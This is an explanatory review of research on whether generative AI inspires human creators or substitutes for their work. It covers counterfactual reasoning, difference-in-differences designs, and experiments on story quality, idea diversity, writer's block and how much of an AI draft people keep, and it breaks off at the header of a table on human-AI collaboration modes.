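# Generative AI and human creators: inspiration effects and substitution effects

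## What inspiration and substitution mean, and where each can occur

Generative AI is software that produces new text, pictures, music or video in response to a written request, called a prompt. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has learned from a vast amount of human writing which words tend to follow others, and it answers a prompt by adding one likely word at a time. An image generator has learned how pictures correspond to their captions. It turns a prompt into a new picture through a partly random process, so the same prompt can produce a different picture each time.

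Both kinds of tool spread widely from 2022 on, and writers and artists have argued about them ever since. A novelist who is stuck can ask a chatbot for ten ways to continue and use one of them, which is inspiration. Substitution occurs if a publisher who might have paid that novelist asks the chatbot for the chapter instead. According to *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, debates often "collapse into a single substitution story", when the larger effect might be to reorganize how people produce creative work, with some human skills becoming more valuable alongside the new tools.

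The inspiration effect occurs when AI output leads a person to create work they would not otherwise have made, or to make their work better. The substitution effect occurs when AI output replaces work that a person would otherwise have made or been paid for.

### What would have happened anyway

In both definitions, "otherwise" refers to a counterfactual, which is what the same person would have made over the same period without AI. The economist Scott Cunningham, in the textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, traces the idea to philosophers such as David Lewis, who described a cause as making "a difference from what would have happened without it". In the usual notation, Y¹ is a writer's output this year with AI, and Y⁰ is the same writer's output in the same year without it. The effect of AI on that writer's output is Y¹ − Y⁰. Only one of these outputs can be observed,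 which is why so much of the evidence is hard to interpret.

Last year's output is a poor estimate of Y⁰. Someone who wrote six stories last year and eight this year may have written the extra two because of AI, or because their child started school and they had more time to write.

Arguments about AI and creativity also go wrong when the two sides choose different baselines. An enthusiast may compare an AI-assisted story with a blank page and see a gain, while a critic compares it with the story the writer would have produced unaided and sees a loss. If both compare it with what would have happened without AI, the answer depends on the writer. If the writer would not have produced a story, the assisted one is a gain. If the writer would have finished one anyway, the assisted story counts as inspiration only to the extent that it is better, and whatever the AI wrote in the writer's place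 counts as substitution.

### Inside a single work

A person writing a story can take either the idea or the wording from an AI. Atzori, Corazzini and Maggian, in a working paper from Ca' Foscari University of Venice, treat asking the AI for an idea and using its language as separate acts. A writer might take a premise from the AI and write every sentence, or bring their own premise and have the AI write the sentences. The AI contributes to both stories, but it displaces the writer's idea in the first and the writer's wording in the second.

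*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between users. People who use AI as a complement ask it for suggestions but still produce most of the final work themselves. People who use it as a substitute give it a minimal prompt and let it produce most of the result, which they may then edit.

As Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, the division is less clear than it sounds. Even people who use AI as a complement replace part of their process. A painter who used to look through other people's pictures for ideas, and now asks a chatbot, has replaced that browsing and the chance discoveries that came with it. An AI suggestion can also be a springboard for new ideas or an anchor that limits them. Doshi and Hauser (2023) describe both possibilities in *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces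 the diversity of novel content*.

The human contribution is the part of a work, or of a body of work, that a person conceived and made. It comes in degrees. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) treats it as the share of the information in the finished text that came from the person. That share falls as the person's input shrinks from a full text for the AI to polish, to a summary, to a title, to only a subject. It also depends on how much information the finished text holds, so a summary of a given size accounts for a smaller share of a text that holds more.

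Before generative AI, hardly anyone needed to measure how much a person had contributed to a story, because a polished, moving story was good evidence that a person had worked on it. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) argues that generative AI is breaking this link, because a work can have every feature that readers associate with a human author without having one. So neither the quality nor the number of finished stories shows how much a person did anymore.

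### Across one creator's output

Total output can rise while the human contribution falls. In a hypothetical example, a writer who makes 10 works a year alone, and would have made 10 again this year, makes 14 with AI. On average, 60% of each work is the writer's own. Output is 40% higher, but the human contribution is equivalent to 8.4 whole works (14 × 0.6), which is 16% lower.

Whether that writer has gained depends on the measure. Readers who like the books have four more of them, but the writer's own contribution has fallen by the equivalent of 1.6 works, which is a loss to anyone who cares how much of the culture people make themselves. Both total output and the writer's own contribution would have risen if the writer's share of the work had stayed above 10 ÷ 14, or about 71%.

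The fall of 1.6 is also a net figure, so it could be the result of larger changes that partly offset each other. The writer may simply have stopped doing 1.6 works' worth of writing. Or the AI may have taken over 5 works' worth of routine writing, while its suggestions led to 3.4 works' worth of new writing that the writer would never have attempted otherwise. The total is 8.4 in both cases, so we can't detect the substantial inspiration in the second case from the total alone.

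This is one reason to look at a creator's whole year as well as at single works. A novelist who lets an AI write the synopsis for an agent has substituted AI text for their own, but if they spend the free afternoon on a short story, they may still do more of their own writing that year. Conversely, an exciting AI suggestion may lead a writer to write one very good story instead of three they already had in mind.

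The baseline matters most for newcomers. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) describes making a book as a decision to enter a market. A creator writes the book if the expected benefit, including money and any other satisfaction, exceeds the cost of writing it. AI lowers that cost, so more books get written. Some come from capable authors who can now write more, or better. Others come from people who could not have written a book without AI. Their baseline is zero, so a book that is 10% their own raises their human contribution from nothing to a tenth of a book. AI has displaced none of their work, but it may displace incumbent creators, meaning those already active before the tool appeared.

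### In the market, including for people who never use AI

An illustrator who has never used an image generator can still lose work to one, because a magazine that would have bought a drawing may generate a picture instead. The illustrator may still make the drawing and post it online, but loses the fee. The definition of substitution includes "or been paid for" to cover such cases. Crowding out is the general term for a fall in human creators' output or income caused by competition from AI-made work.

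Competing books do not have to be good to reduce what other books earn. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) uses "dilution" to mean that each book earns less because substitutable books have crowded the market. Suppose readers spend a fixed sum on romances each month and the number of romances triples. Even if each new book sells only a few copies, their combined sales leave less money for the books that were already there.

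AI-made work can also help people who don't use AI. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares two effects on an art-sharing site. Business-stealing is the attention that AI-made pictures take from human artists. Market expansion is the extra traffic those pictures bring to the site, some of which may reach human work. Artists who don't use AI lose out overall unless market expansion is at least as large as business-stealing. The site's owners can benefit in either case, as long as total traffic grows.

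In the longer term, AI tools may depend on the people they compete with. *Human-vs-GenAI Content Creation Competition*, a theoretical paper by Yao and colleagues (2024), examines whether human and AI-based creators will settle into symbiosis or conflict. It raises the concern that if AI pushes out productive, high-quality human creators, the quality of AI output will decline too.

Collective diversity is how much the works of a group differ from one another, so it can also be seen only across many people. Suppose ten writers each ask a chatbot for a ghost story, and each gets a good one set in a lighthouse. Each writer may have done better than they would have alone, but an anthology of the stories would still be repetitive. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) treat the creativity of AI-assisted people and the diversity of their ideas as separate outcomes in *Generative AI and Creativity*.

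People come up with the same ideas even without AI. If you asked a hundred people what to do with a brick, many would suggest using it to prop open a door. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) therefore uses the overlap among unaided people as its baseline and counts only the "excess crowding" above it.

Zhong and colleagues offer one reason to care about diversity even if each story is good, building on Joseph Henrich's model of how skills accumulate over generations. Each learner copies the most skilled person they can find, whose skill is z. The learner's result typically falls short of z by α, and results vary around that typical level with a spread β. Progress comes from the few who, by luck or by deviating, end up better than the person they copied. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI shrinks both α and β, and more so when it is a substitute. A smaller α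 raises the typical result, but a smaller β leaves fewer outliers for the next generation to learn from. If these assumptions hold, a tool could help nearly every user and still slow the group's progress.

### How both effects can be true at once

In another invented example, ten writers on a story site would each have posted 10 stories this year without AI. Three of them use AI only for ideas, write every word themselves, and post 14 each. The other seven don't use AI. They see that readers have moved to AI-made stories, get discouraged, and post 8 each. Together, the ten writers post 42 + 56 = 98 stories, compared with 100 without AI.

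AI inspired 12 additional stories and crowded out 14, so anyone looking only at the total would conclude that it had almost no effect. The three users could honestly tell an interviewer about inspiration and the other seven about loss, but neither group's experience represents the whole site.

### Separating an effect from a difference that was already there

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can give misleading results because of selection. The two groups may have differed before anyone used AI, and an observer can mistake that difference for an effect of AI.

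Suppose the writers who take up AI are the energetic ones, who would each have made 12 works this year without it, while the other writers each make 8. AI adds 1 work per user, so an observer sees 13 works against 8, but AI caused only 1 of the 5 extra works. Now suppose blocked writers take up AI instead. They would each have made 5 works without it and make 7 with it, while the others still make 8. AI looks harmful, although it added 2 works per user. Cunningham makes the same point with a hypothetical hospital where ventilators lengthen life by 0.6 years on average, yet patients on ventilators live 0.4 years less than the others, because the doctor mostly gave ventilators to patients who would have done badly without them.

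If a coin toss decides who gets the AI, the two groups would have done about equally well without it, so any remaining selection is due to chance. Researchers can arrange that in a laboratory, but they can't randomize the arrival of image generators on the internet. To study events like that, they often use difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call "arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design". Quasi-experimental means using events that no researcher controlled as something like an experiment.

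The method compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group. Its simplest form uses four numbers. The made-up numbers below are each group's average number of works per artist in the year before an image generator appears and the year after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators (more exposed) | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Sculptors (less exposed) | 8 | 7 | −1 |

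The illustrators' drop of 5 might reflect AI, a recession, or a popular new video game. The sculptors experienced the same recession and game, so their drop of 1 serves as an estimate of the effect of everything except AI. Subtracting it gives an estimated AI effect on illustrators of −5 − (−1) = −4 works each. Illustrators made far more works than sculptors to begin with, but that doesn't affect the estimate because the calculation uses only the changes.

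The method does need an assumption called parallel trends, which here means that without AI, illustrators would also have dropped by 1. Nobody can check this directly. Cunningham's chapter *Difference in differences* gives two invented datasets that look identical to a researcher, and the method returns 29.99 for both, though the true effect is 30 in one and 4.96 in the other. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together before the event. It is reassuring if they did, but it doesn't prove that they would have kept doing so without the event.

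The estimated effect can even depend on whether changes are measured in works or percentages. The sculptors' drop from 8 to 7 is one work, or 12.5%. If a bad year cuts everyone's output by the same percentage, illustrators would have fallen to 17.5 without AI, and the effect is −2.5 rather than −4.

The comparison group also has to be unaffected by AI. Suppose there was no recession and no game, and the sculptors made one work fewer because AI-made pictures had discouraged them too. The true effect on illustrators is then the full −5, but the method understates it by subtracting the sculptors' decline. Generative AI reaches nearly every kind of creative work, so an unaffected group may be hard to find.

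## How AI ideas affect people who are starting a piece

A comparison group that AI hasn't touched is much easier to find in a laboratory than in a market. Many experiments look at the very start of a piece, when the AI supplies a premise or a few suggestions and the person still does the writing. (Asking for a complete AI draft and revising it is a different process.)

### Springboard or anchor

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, the published version of their 2023 paper, set out two rival predictions. The first is that an AI idea might give a writer something to write about. A writer who reads "a mapmaker finds an island that moves" may start wondering who is moving it, or may reject the island and think of a whale instead. The second is that the idea might cause anchoring, which means staying close to the first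 idea or draft one is shown. The writer would then never reach the story they would have found on their own, and if the AI suggests similar islands to everybody, anchoring will also make writers' stories resemble each other.

Doshi and Hauser point out that both can happen to the same writer. The springboard prediction also combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that an AI idea improves a story someone was going to write anyway. The other is that it helps someone who is stuck start a story they otherwise wouldn't have written. Researchers have tested the first claim many times but have rarely tested the second.

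### An early experiment with eight-sentence stories

Doshi and Hauser recruited people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, without selecting them for writing skill. They analysed stories by 293 writers. Each had to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. Doshi and Hauser randomly gave each writer no access to AI, the option to request one AI idea, or the option to request up to five.

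The ideas came from GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Writers pressed a button to send it a fixed request for a three-sentence summary of a story on their subject. They couldn't alter the request, reply to the AI, or copy and paste its output. The experiment therefore comes close to testing the effect of ideas alone, although a three-sentence plot summary is a lot of help with an eight-sentence story.

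Of the 100 people offered one AI idea, 82 accepted, as did 93 of the 98 offered five. Doshi and Hauser analyzed everyone in their assigned group, including those who never requested an idea, so that people's choice to use AI wouldn't bias the comparison.

Another 600 people then read six stories each and rated them from 1 to 9, without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas. The novelty score averages how novel, original and rare a story seemed. The usefulness score averages how well it suited its audience, how feasible it would be to develop into a book, and how likely a publisher would be to do that.

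| | No AI idea | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Novelty | 3.85 | +0.21 (5.4%) | +0.31 (8.1%) |
| Usefulness | 5.02 | +0.19 (3.7%) | +0.45 (9.0%) |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100) | 89.96 | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Similarity to an AI idea (0–100) | 82.85 | +4.29 | +4.11 |

Readers also found the stories from both AI groups more enjoyable and more likely to contain a twist, but no funnier. The gains are modest, since a third of a point on a nine-point scale is easy to miss in any one story, and the group a writer was in accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The writers don't seem to have noticed the difference either. Those with access to AI ideas rated their own stories no higher than the others did.

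The less creative writers gained most. Before writing, participants listed ten words as different in meaning as possible, a quick test of creativity called the divergent association task. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, and readers judged their stories up to 26.6% better written. The gain shrank as scores rose. On Doshi and Hauser's fitted line, the extra novelty from five ideas falls to zero at a score of about 90, two standard deviations above the average of 77. So the ideas brought weaker writers up to roughly the level of stronger ones, but there was no sign that they improved the best stories. A ten-word test is a limited measure of talent, and Doshi and Hauser did not study professional writers.

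The last two rows of the table show the anchoring. To compare texts, Doshi and Hauser used embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Stories by writers with access to AI ideas were about 5% closer to an AI idea than stories by unaided writers, which were compared with a randomly chosen AI idea on the same subject. The stories by writers with access were also closer to one another. The increase was 0.87 points on a 100-point scale, or about a tenth of the 8.1-point range between the least and most typical unaided stories.

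The group with five ideas improved more in quality than the group with one and showed no more similarity. A choice of starting points may therefore be better than a single suggestion. But Doshi and Hauser measured closeness only to the first idea each writer requested, so a writer who followed their third idea would look less anchored than they were.

Access to AI ideas improved these stories on average, but the experiment doesn't show how often a suggestion led writers to new ideas of their own. Some of the improvement may have come from substitution, since a weak writer who replaces a dull premise with a better one from GPT-4 also gets higher ratings.

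### What later experiments add

Holzner and colleagues pooled the results of 28 studies they had found by May 2025. They converted each result to Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. People working with AI scored higher on creativity than people working alone (g = 0.27). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 61% of people without it. The ideas of people working with AI were also less diverse, and this effect was much larger (g = −0.86).

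Both estimates are less certain than they look. The creativity estimate rests on 21 comparisons with 2,798 participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.53, so the true average effect could be close to zero. Removing a single study can make the interval include zero. The diversity estimate stays clearly negative whichever study is removed, but it comes from only six comparisons in four studies. Two of the six are from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, so the estimate is broader than theirs but not an independent check on it.

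The results also varied a lot with who took part and what they did. Laypeople gained (g = 0.65), while academic and business participants showed no detectable gain. This fits Doshi and Hauser's finding that less creative writers benefit most. Participants did better with AI when inventing products (g = 0.74), but the estimate for creative writing was only 0.05, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.51. That interval includes both a useful gain and a real loss, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the modest improvement in the eight-sentence stories.

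Surprisingly, people gained more from GPT-3.5 (0.59) than from its stronger successor, GPT-4 (0.09). The GPT-3.5 studies may have used different tasks and participants from the GPT-4 studies, so this difference is not good evidence that a weaker model is better at inspiring people.

Brainstorming with ChatGPT can make different people's ideas more alike. In earlier experiments, people using ChatGPT had come up with more original and useful ideas than people working alone or with a search engine. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed the data to see how much the ideas overlapped. When participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared overlapping concepts, according to *New in Nature*, an account from the Mack Institute, the Wharton School centre where two of the researchers work. Penn Today reports that only 6% of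 the ideas made with AI were unique, while those from people without AI were entirely unique. The Mack Institute presents the toy task as a striking example, so it probably isn't typical.

The overlap begins with the AI's suggestions. The novelist Annalee Newitz tried the request for stories on the open seas and told Michigan Public (2024) that the AI kept bringing in treasure, often with some version of "the real treasure was…". Output from a newer model was also repetitive. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked for creative explanations of why stars might be vanishing one by one. Their human examples include a drifting cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist rubbing out an illusion. Their three examples from Qwen3, a 2025 model, are a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of something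 like dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

### How individual gains become a collective loss

Nguyen and colleagues also work out what happens as more people in a group adopt the same AI. They define a group's diversity as the average difference between two works picked at random from it. If a share x of people use the AI, the pair might be two unaided works, two assisted works, or one of each. So the group's diversity is:

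(1 − x)² × D(unaided, unaided) + x² × D(assisted, assisted) + 2x(1 − x) × D(unaided, assisted)

In a hypothetical example, the average difference between two works is 0.6 if both are unaided, 0.4 if both are AI-assisted, and 0.6 if only one is assisted. Diversity, the average difference across all pairs, is then 0.6 if nobody in the group uses AI, 0.55 if half do, and 0.4 if everyone does. It falls by 0.05 when the first half of the group adopts AI and by another 0.15 when the second half does.

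If assisted works are unlike anything people write alone, so that an assisted and an unassisted work differ by 0.65, then diversity at 20% adoption is about 0.61, slightly higher than with no AI. A few people with strange new suggestions can therefore add variety. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, however, diversity generally fell as adoption rose. Participants wrote hypotheses and stories of three to five sentences, with the AI drafting or finishing the text.

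Average quality, by contrast, rises by the same amount with each new user. A writer who adopts the tool sees their own story improve but has no reason to notice that it has become more like other people's. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person acts sensibly but the group ends up worse off.

Anchoring on AI ideas makes a group's stories alike only if the ideas themselves are alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) tested this with a modified version of Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The researchers had OpenAI's o1-preview model invent ten contrasting personas and kept 30 plot ideas from each. Stories written from these plots were, as a group, at least as diverse as stories written without AI. Writers may have stayed just as close to the ideas they saw, but those ideas were more varied.

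*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared product ideas from people with ideas from AI alone. It found that newer models gave more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. Pooling ideas from several companies' models, or assigning the AI random personas, brought diversity almost up to the human level. A careful user today may therefore see less of the strong sameness that researchers measured with GPT-4, but someone who types a bare request into one chatbot will get less variety than a careful user.

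Terwiesch and colleagues also ask what purpose diversity serves. A company looking for a product can discard bad ideas, so only the best one matters. AI's ideas were seven times as likely as human ones to rank in the top 10% for customers' willingness to buy. Having AI rewrite the human ideas in its own style didn't meaningfully change their scores, so better wording doesn't explain the difference. Some loss of variety may therefore be acceptable to an individual who wants one good premise, but it would be a problem for an anthology editor who receives the same premise forty times.

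*Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues, who found that writers' ideas resembled the AI's more closely if they used it from the outset than if they first worked alone. It also cites evidence that help from an image generator made people fixate more on an example they had been shown at the start. In an essay-writing experiment, *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people using an AI assistant finished only about 24 seconds (roughly 10%) sooner, even though about 31% of their text came from the AI. Evaluating its suggestions had likely taken time away from forming their own ideas.

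Writers can protect their own first thoughts by waiting a while before using AI, but waiting doesn't help those who don't have any yet. The argument that AI gives writers a starting point is most appealing in their case.

### Does AI relieve writer's block?

*Sparking creativity* credits the psychoanalyst Edmund Bergler with introducing the concept of writer's block and notes that creative blocks can cause distress and lost income. *Writers Gonna Wait* (2021) quotes Rose's definition of writer's block as "an inability to begin or continue writing" in someone who is competent enough and wants to write. This definition covers both a novelist who hasn't started a book in two years and a student who has been stuck on one paragraph for a few hours, and an AI suggestion might easily help one but not the other.

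Short stalls are easier to study than long ones. In *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) asked 16 engineers to spend 40 minutes writing a short story without AI and to report whenever they felt blocked. They made 152 reports, an average of 9.5 each, most often because they needed ideas. The typical pause before those reports was 27 seconds, compared with 76 seconds before reports of trouble deciding on the story's aim.

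When the engineers ran out of ideas, they were on average 17 minutes in and had usually written some notes and part of the story. So the need for ideas recurs throughout the writing. But most of the engineers were new to fiction, and a chime sounded after every ten seconds of inactivity to remind them to report. One said the chime sometimes made them lose their train of thought, so it may have caused a few of the recorded blocks.

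The experiment that comes closest to directly testing whether AI helps people get unstuck used a much older model. In *CatAlyst* (Arakawa, Yakura and Goto, 2023), 12 people wrote short essays in Japanese. After 45 seconds of inactivity, a notification showed either the first sentence of an AI-written continuation of the essay or an encouraging message, depending on the condition. Each person also wrote one essay with no notifications.

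People returned to the page after an average of 18.8 seconds when a notification showed an AI continuation, compared with 135 seconds when it showed an encouraging message. With the AI continuation, they also typed more just after returning and reported less frustration. Much of the difference in return time came from the encouraging messages becoming less effective with repetition. The two kinds of notification did not detectably differ the first time each person saw one. A few people who stayed away for more than ten minutes also raised the average for the encouraging messages.

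The experiment defined "coming back" loosely enough that moving the mouse counted. Neither the total writing time nor the quality of the essays differed significantly between conditions, though with only 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It suggests that a rough AI continuation can draw a distracted person back to work, but all the participants had already started writing, and someone who leaves to watch a video isn't necessarily blocked. The AI also offered text, not just ideas.

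There is little other direct evidence on whether AI ideas help blocked writers. It is hard to find a trial that recruited writers who said they were blocked, gave AI ideas to a random half, and measured the time to a first sentence or the number of pieces left unfinished. Even studies of tools designed to help with block tend not to test this. *PromptCanvas* (Amin, Kühle and colleagues, 2025) lists overcoming creative blocks among its design goals, but its evidence consists of ratings of the software by 18 people in a laboratory study and 10 more in a field study.

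Testimony is easier to find. In *University students describe how they adopt AI for writing and research*, one student says that bouncing ideas off ChatGPT "allowed me to break out of writer's block". *Would you use AI to break writer's block?* (Redhouse, Van Luyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Bloomsbury Publishing, who says of authors that AI "gets them back in the zone". The student can't know how long the block would have lasted without ChatGPT, and the chief executive is describing other people's experience. He also says that the AI "writes the first paragraph, or first chapter", so at least some of this help is also substitution, because the AI has written the opening for the author.

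### Why paid experiments miss the pieces nobody would have begun

Experiments on story quality, however large, can't show whether AI ideas lead people to start a piece, because they require everyone to write, and someone who would otherwise put off a story for years will write one if they are paid to. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes a study in which participants had five minutes to outline a story and 20 minutes to write it. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, a laboratory study from Venice by Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026), people also arrived to do a writing task.

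In Doshi and Hauser's study, only 13 of the people who agreed to take part dropped out. The three groups had 98, 100 and 98 finishers before the researchers removed three unaided writers who admitted using AI. If the random draw split people about evenly, AI ideas made almost no difference to whether a story got finished. There was little room for such an effect, because participants were paid and stories were limited to eight sentences.

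Suppose 100 people each have a vague wish to write a story. Without AI, 30 of them would write one, and readers would rate those stories 6 out of 9 on average. With AI ideas, the same 30 people write slightly better stories, averaging 6.3, and another 15 start writing and produce stories that average 4. The number of stories rises by half. An experiment that pays all 100 people to write would get 100 stories with AI and 100 without, so it would record some change in quality but miss the increase in the number of stories.

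Someone who looked only at the stories people chose to write would make a different mistake, concluding that AI made people's stories worse. AI made nobody's story worse, but the stories' average rating falls from 6 to about 5.5 because the 15 new ones are weaker.

To measure whether AI ideas lead people to start and finish more pieces, researchers would have to pay participants whether or not they wrote anything, give AI ideas to a random half, and, some months later, count what each group had started and finished. They would also need to ask what else participants had been working on, since a story that AI prompted might have replaced another one.

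## What people do with an AI draft, and who then counts as its author

The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study could read an AI-generated idea but had to write the story themselves. People using an ordinary chatbot usually ask it for the whole piece. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Nathanael Jo and Manish Raghavan of MIT tracked what people did with the drafts they got back. They saved every message people sent to the AI and a copy of each person's text every five seconds.

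Jo and Raghavan ran two trials on Prolific and registered their main hypotheses and analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. In the story trial, 200 people outlined a short story without AI and then had up to 20 minutes to write it in 250 to 350 words. In the pitch trial, 400 people had up to nine minutes to write a 100-to-125-word sales pitch for a digital camera from a list of its features.

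A random half of the people in each trial wrote alone. The other half had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini beside their text. They had to send it at least one message but were free to ignore its answers. Jo and Raghavan also promised each person a bonus for either originality or technical quality, chosen at random. For stories, technical quality meant clear organization and correct grammar, spelling and punctuation.

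### From first draft to submission

Of the people with AI, 91% in the story trial and 83% in the pitch trial asked it for at least one complete draft, but they rarely submitted a draft unchanged. The story writers sent the AI 357 messages. They asked for a full story in 30% of them, for edits such as making the text shorter in 38%, and for an opinion or help with the story in another 14%.

The AI's drafts were very similar. Many stories opened with "I woke up in…", or with a narrator who gave a name and then a character sketch. Averaged over the embedding measures, first drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the finished texts were. People made their texts less alike partly by rewriting them and partly by sending the AI more specific requests.

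People's changes to their AI drafts did not fully remove the similarity between them. Jo and Raghavan used seven embedding models to test whether AI users' finished texts were more alike than texts people had written alone. Across two trials and two rewards, they were significantly more alike in 19 of the 28 tests. All seven models were applied to the same stories, so their results will tend to be similar, and this is weaker evidence than 19 separate experiments would be.

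In the story trial, AI users' wording had become about as varied as everyone else's by the time they submitted, but their stories were still alike in style and in how they unfolded. It seems easier to change a draft's wording than its style or structure.

Everyone in these trials had to submit a text, so any AI wording they kept was a substitute for their own, even when the plot was theirs. Story writers with AI spent 18.6 minutes writing on average, compared with 20.6 for those without it. The time saving was small, probably because they had to read and fix what the AI gave them.

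### The adoption score

To measure how much of a draft survives, Jo and Raghavan calculate an adoption score:

adoption score = word sequences that came from the AI ÷ all word sequences in the finished text

They search the AI's messages for every run of *n* consecutive words in the finished text. If they find a run, they check the prompt that produced the earliest message containing it. If the run also appears in that prompt, it counts as the user's, because the AI was only repeating it.

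Suppose a writer asks for a story about "a baker who finds a ring", and the AI offers "Marta finds a ring in the dough and hides it from her sister." The writer changes this to "Marta finds a ring in the dough and sells it that night." The new sentence has 12 words, so it contains ten overlapping runs of three words.

| Runs of three words | Where they first appeared | Number |
|---|---|---|
| "Marta finds a", "a ring in", "ring in the", "in the dough", "the dough and" | The AI's draft | 5 |
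| "finds a ring" | The writer's prompt | 1 |
| "dough and sells", "and sells it", "sells it that", "it that night" | The writer's revision | 4 |

The adoption score is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. With runs of ten words it would be zero, because the sentence has only three such runs and all include "sells", so the choice of *n* matters for short texts. Jo and Raghavan used runs of ten words for the stories and three for the pitches, and found that other lengths ranked people in much the same way.

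The score measures wording, not ideas, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the human contribution was 30%. Someone who retells the AI's plot in new words scores close to zero, while someone who dictates the whole plot and has the AI write it could score close to one. Jo and Raghavan also tried a version that compares the meaning of sentences. It catches close paraphrase and gave similar results, but it would also miss a borrowed premise.

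In both trials, the scores had two peaks because most people kept either a great deal of the AI's wording or very little. This makes the average misleading. If half the writers keep 90% and the other half keep 10%, the average is 50%, even though no writer kept close to that amount.

### Rewarding originality

People using AI wrote more varied pitches when they expected a reward for originality, according to six of the seven embedding measures. In the story trial, the difference was mostly in the same direction but too small to rule out chance, with only 50 people in each group. Neither group of AI users produced work as varied as that of people writing alone.

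People seeking originality still used the AI but kept less of its text. In the pitch trial, the median adoption score was 0.87 under the quality reward and 0.67 under the originality reward. More careful prompting seems to have added little variety. Story writers seeking originality spent up to 50% more time on their prompts without a matching gain in variety, while pitch writers hardly changed their prompting and gained a lot of variety. Jo and Raghavan infer that much of the variety came from people's own edits.

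Only the top entries earned the originality bonus, whereas anyone who met the standard for technical quality could earn the quality bonus. Competition may therefore have mattered as much as the request to be original. An AI judge also gave the originality group's texts somewhat lower marks for technical quality. Weaker writing doesn't fully explain the variety, though, because that group's pitches still varied more when Jo and Raghavan compared only pitches with the same mark.

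Story writers with low adoption scores wrote stories about as varied as those of people without AI, while high adopters' stories were more alike. This doesn't show that keeping less of a draft would make anyone as original as someone writing alone, because participants were randomly assigned AI access and an expected reward but chose for themselves how much of the draft to keep. One participant, who objected to AI in creative writing "as a novelist myself", would probably have written a distinctive story in any group. High adopters reported more experience of writing with AI. A writer with an odd plot may also discard the draft because it doesn't fit, in which case the originality causes the low adoption.

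This is another case of selection, so the comparison of high and low adopters is only descriptive. Jo and Raghavan split people at the median, so many "low" adopters in the pitch trial had still kept a lot of AI text.

### Who writes first

People in these trials could use the AI however they liked. Other researchers have assigned specific tasks to the person and the AI, which allows a fairer test of whether the order matters.

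In *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2024) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. They randomly assigned each student to one of three ways of using it. Some let the AI do everything and could only approve or reject the result. Some wrote their own idea and outline, and the AI then drafted and edited the story. The rest worked with the AI at every stage.

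Readers rated stories made entirely by AI about a third of a point lower on a seven-point scale than stories from either of the other groups. They found the AI stories less interesting and less coherent, but not less original. Students who wrote only the idea and outline did as well as those who worked with the AI throughout. A person's plan may therefore matter more to readers than who writes the sentences.

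The plan also affected how varied the stories were. Average similarity between stories was 0.71 when students did the outlining, 0.74 when they shared every stage with the AI, and 0.78 when the AI did everything. The students' unaided stories averaged 0.65, but that comparison is less reliable because students always wrote the unaided story first. A student who had already used their best childhood memory might have written something more generic on the second day with or without ChatGPT.

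Stronger writers lost the most when the AI did everything. Some students had written much better stories than others on the first day, but that advantage disappeared when students could only approve or reject what the AI wrote. One student in this group felt "super removed from the content of the story". Few people outside an experiment would accept such a restriction, and ChatGPT 3.5 was already an old model in 2024. The result is best taken as evidence of what happens when nobody revises the AI's draft.

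Experts also did badly with AI drafts in an advertising experiment. Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, asked experts and non-experts to write ads, then ran the ads on social media and counted clicks. An AI ghostwriter that did most of the writing gave no significant benefit overall and made experts' ads worse, which Chen and Chan attribute to anchoring on the AI's text. An AI that only commented on people's own drafts helped the non-experts, but it also made their ads more similar in content to the experts' ads.

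Having an AI do the writing can still produce the best work. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people for new uses for parts of a car, such as its cameras or sensors. They randomly assigned people to work alone or with GPT-4.1 in one of four ways. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas. In the table, a higher diversity figure means a group's ideas differed more from one another, and ownership is how strongly people felt the idea was theirs, on a scale from 1 to 7.

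| What the AI did | Quality | Diversity | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
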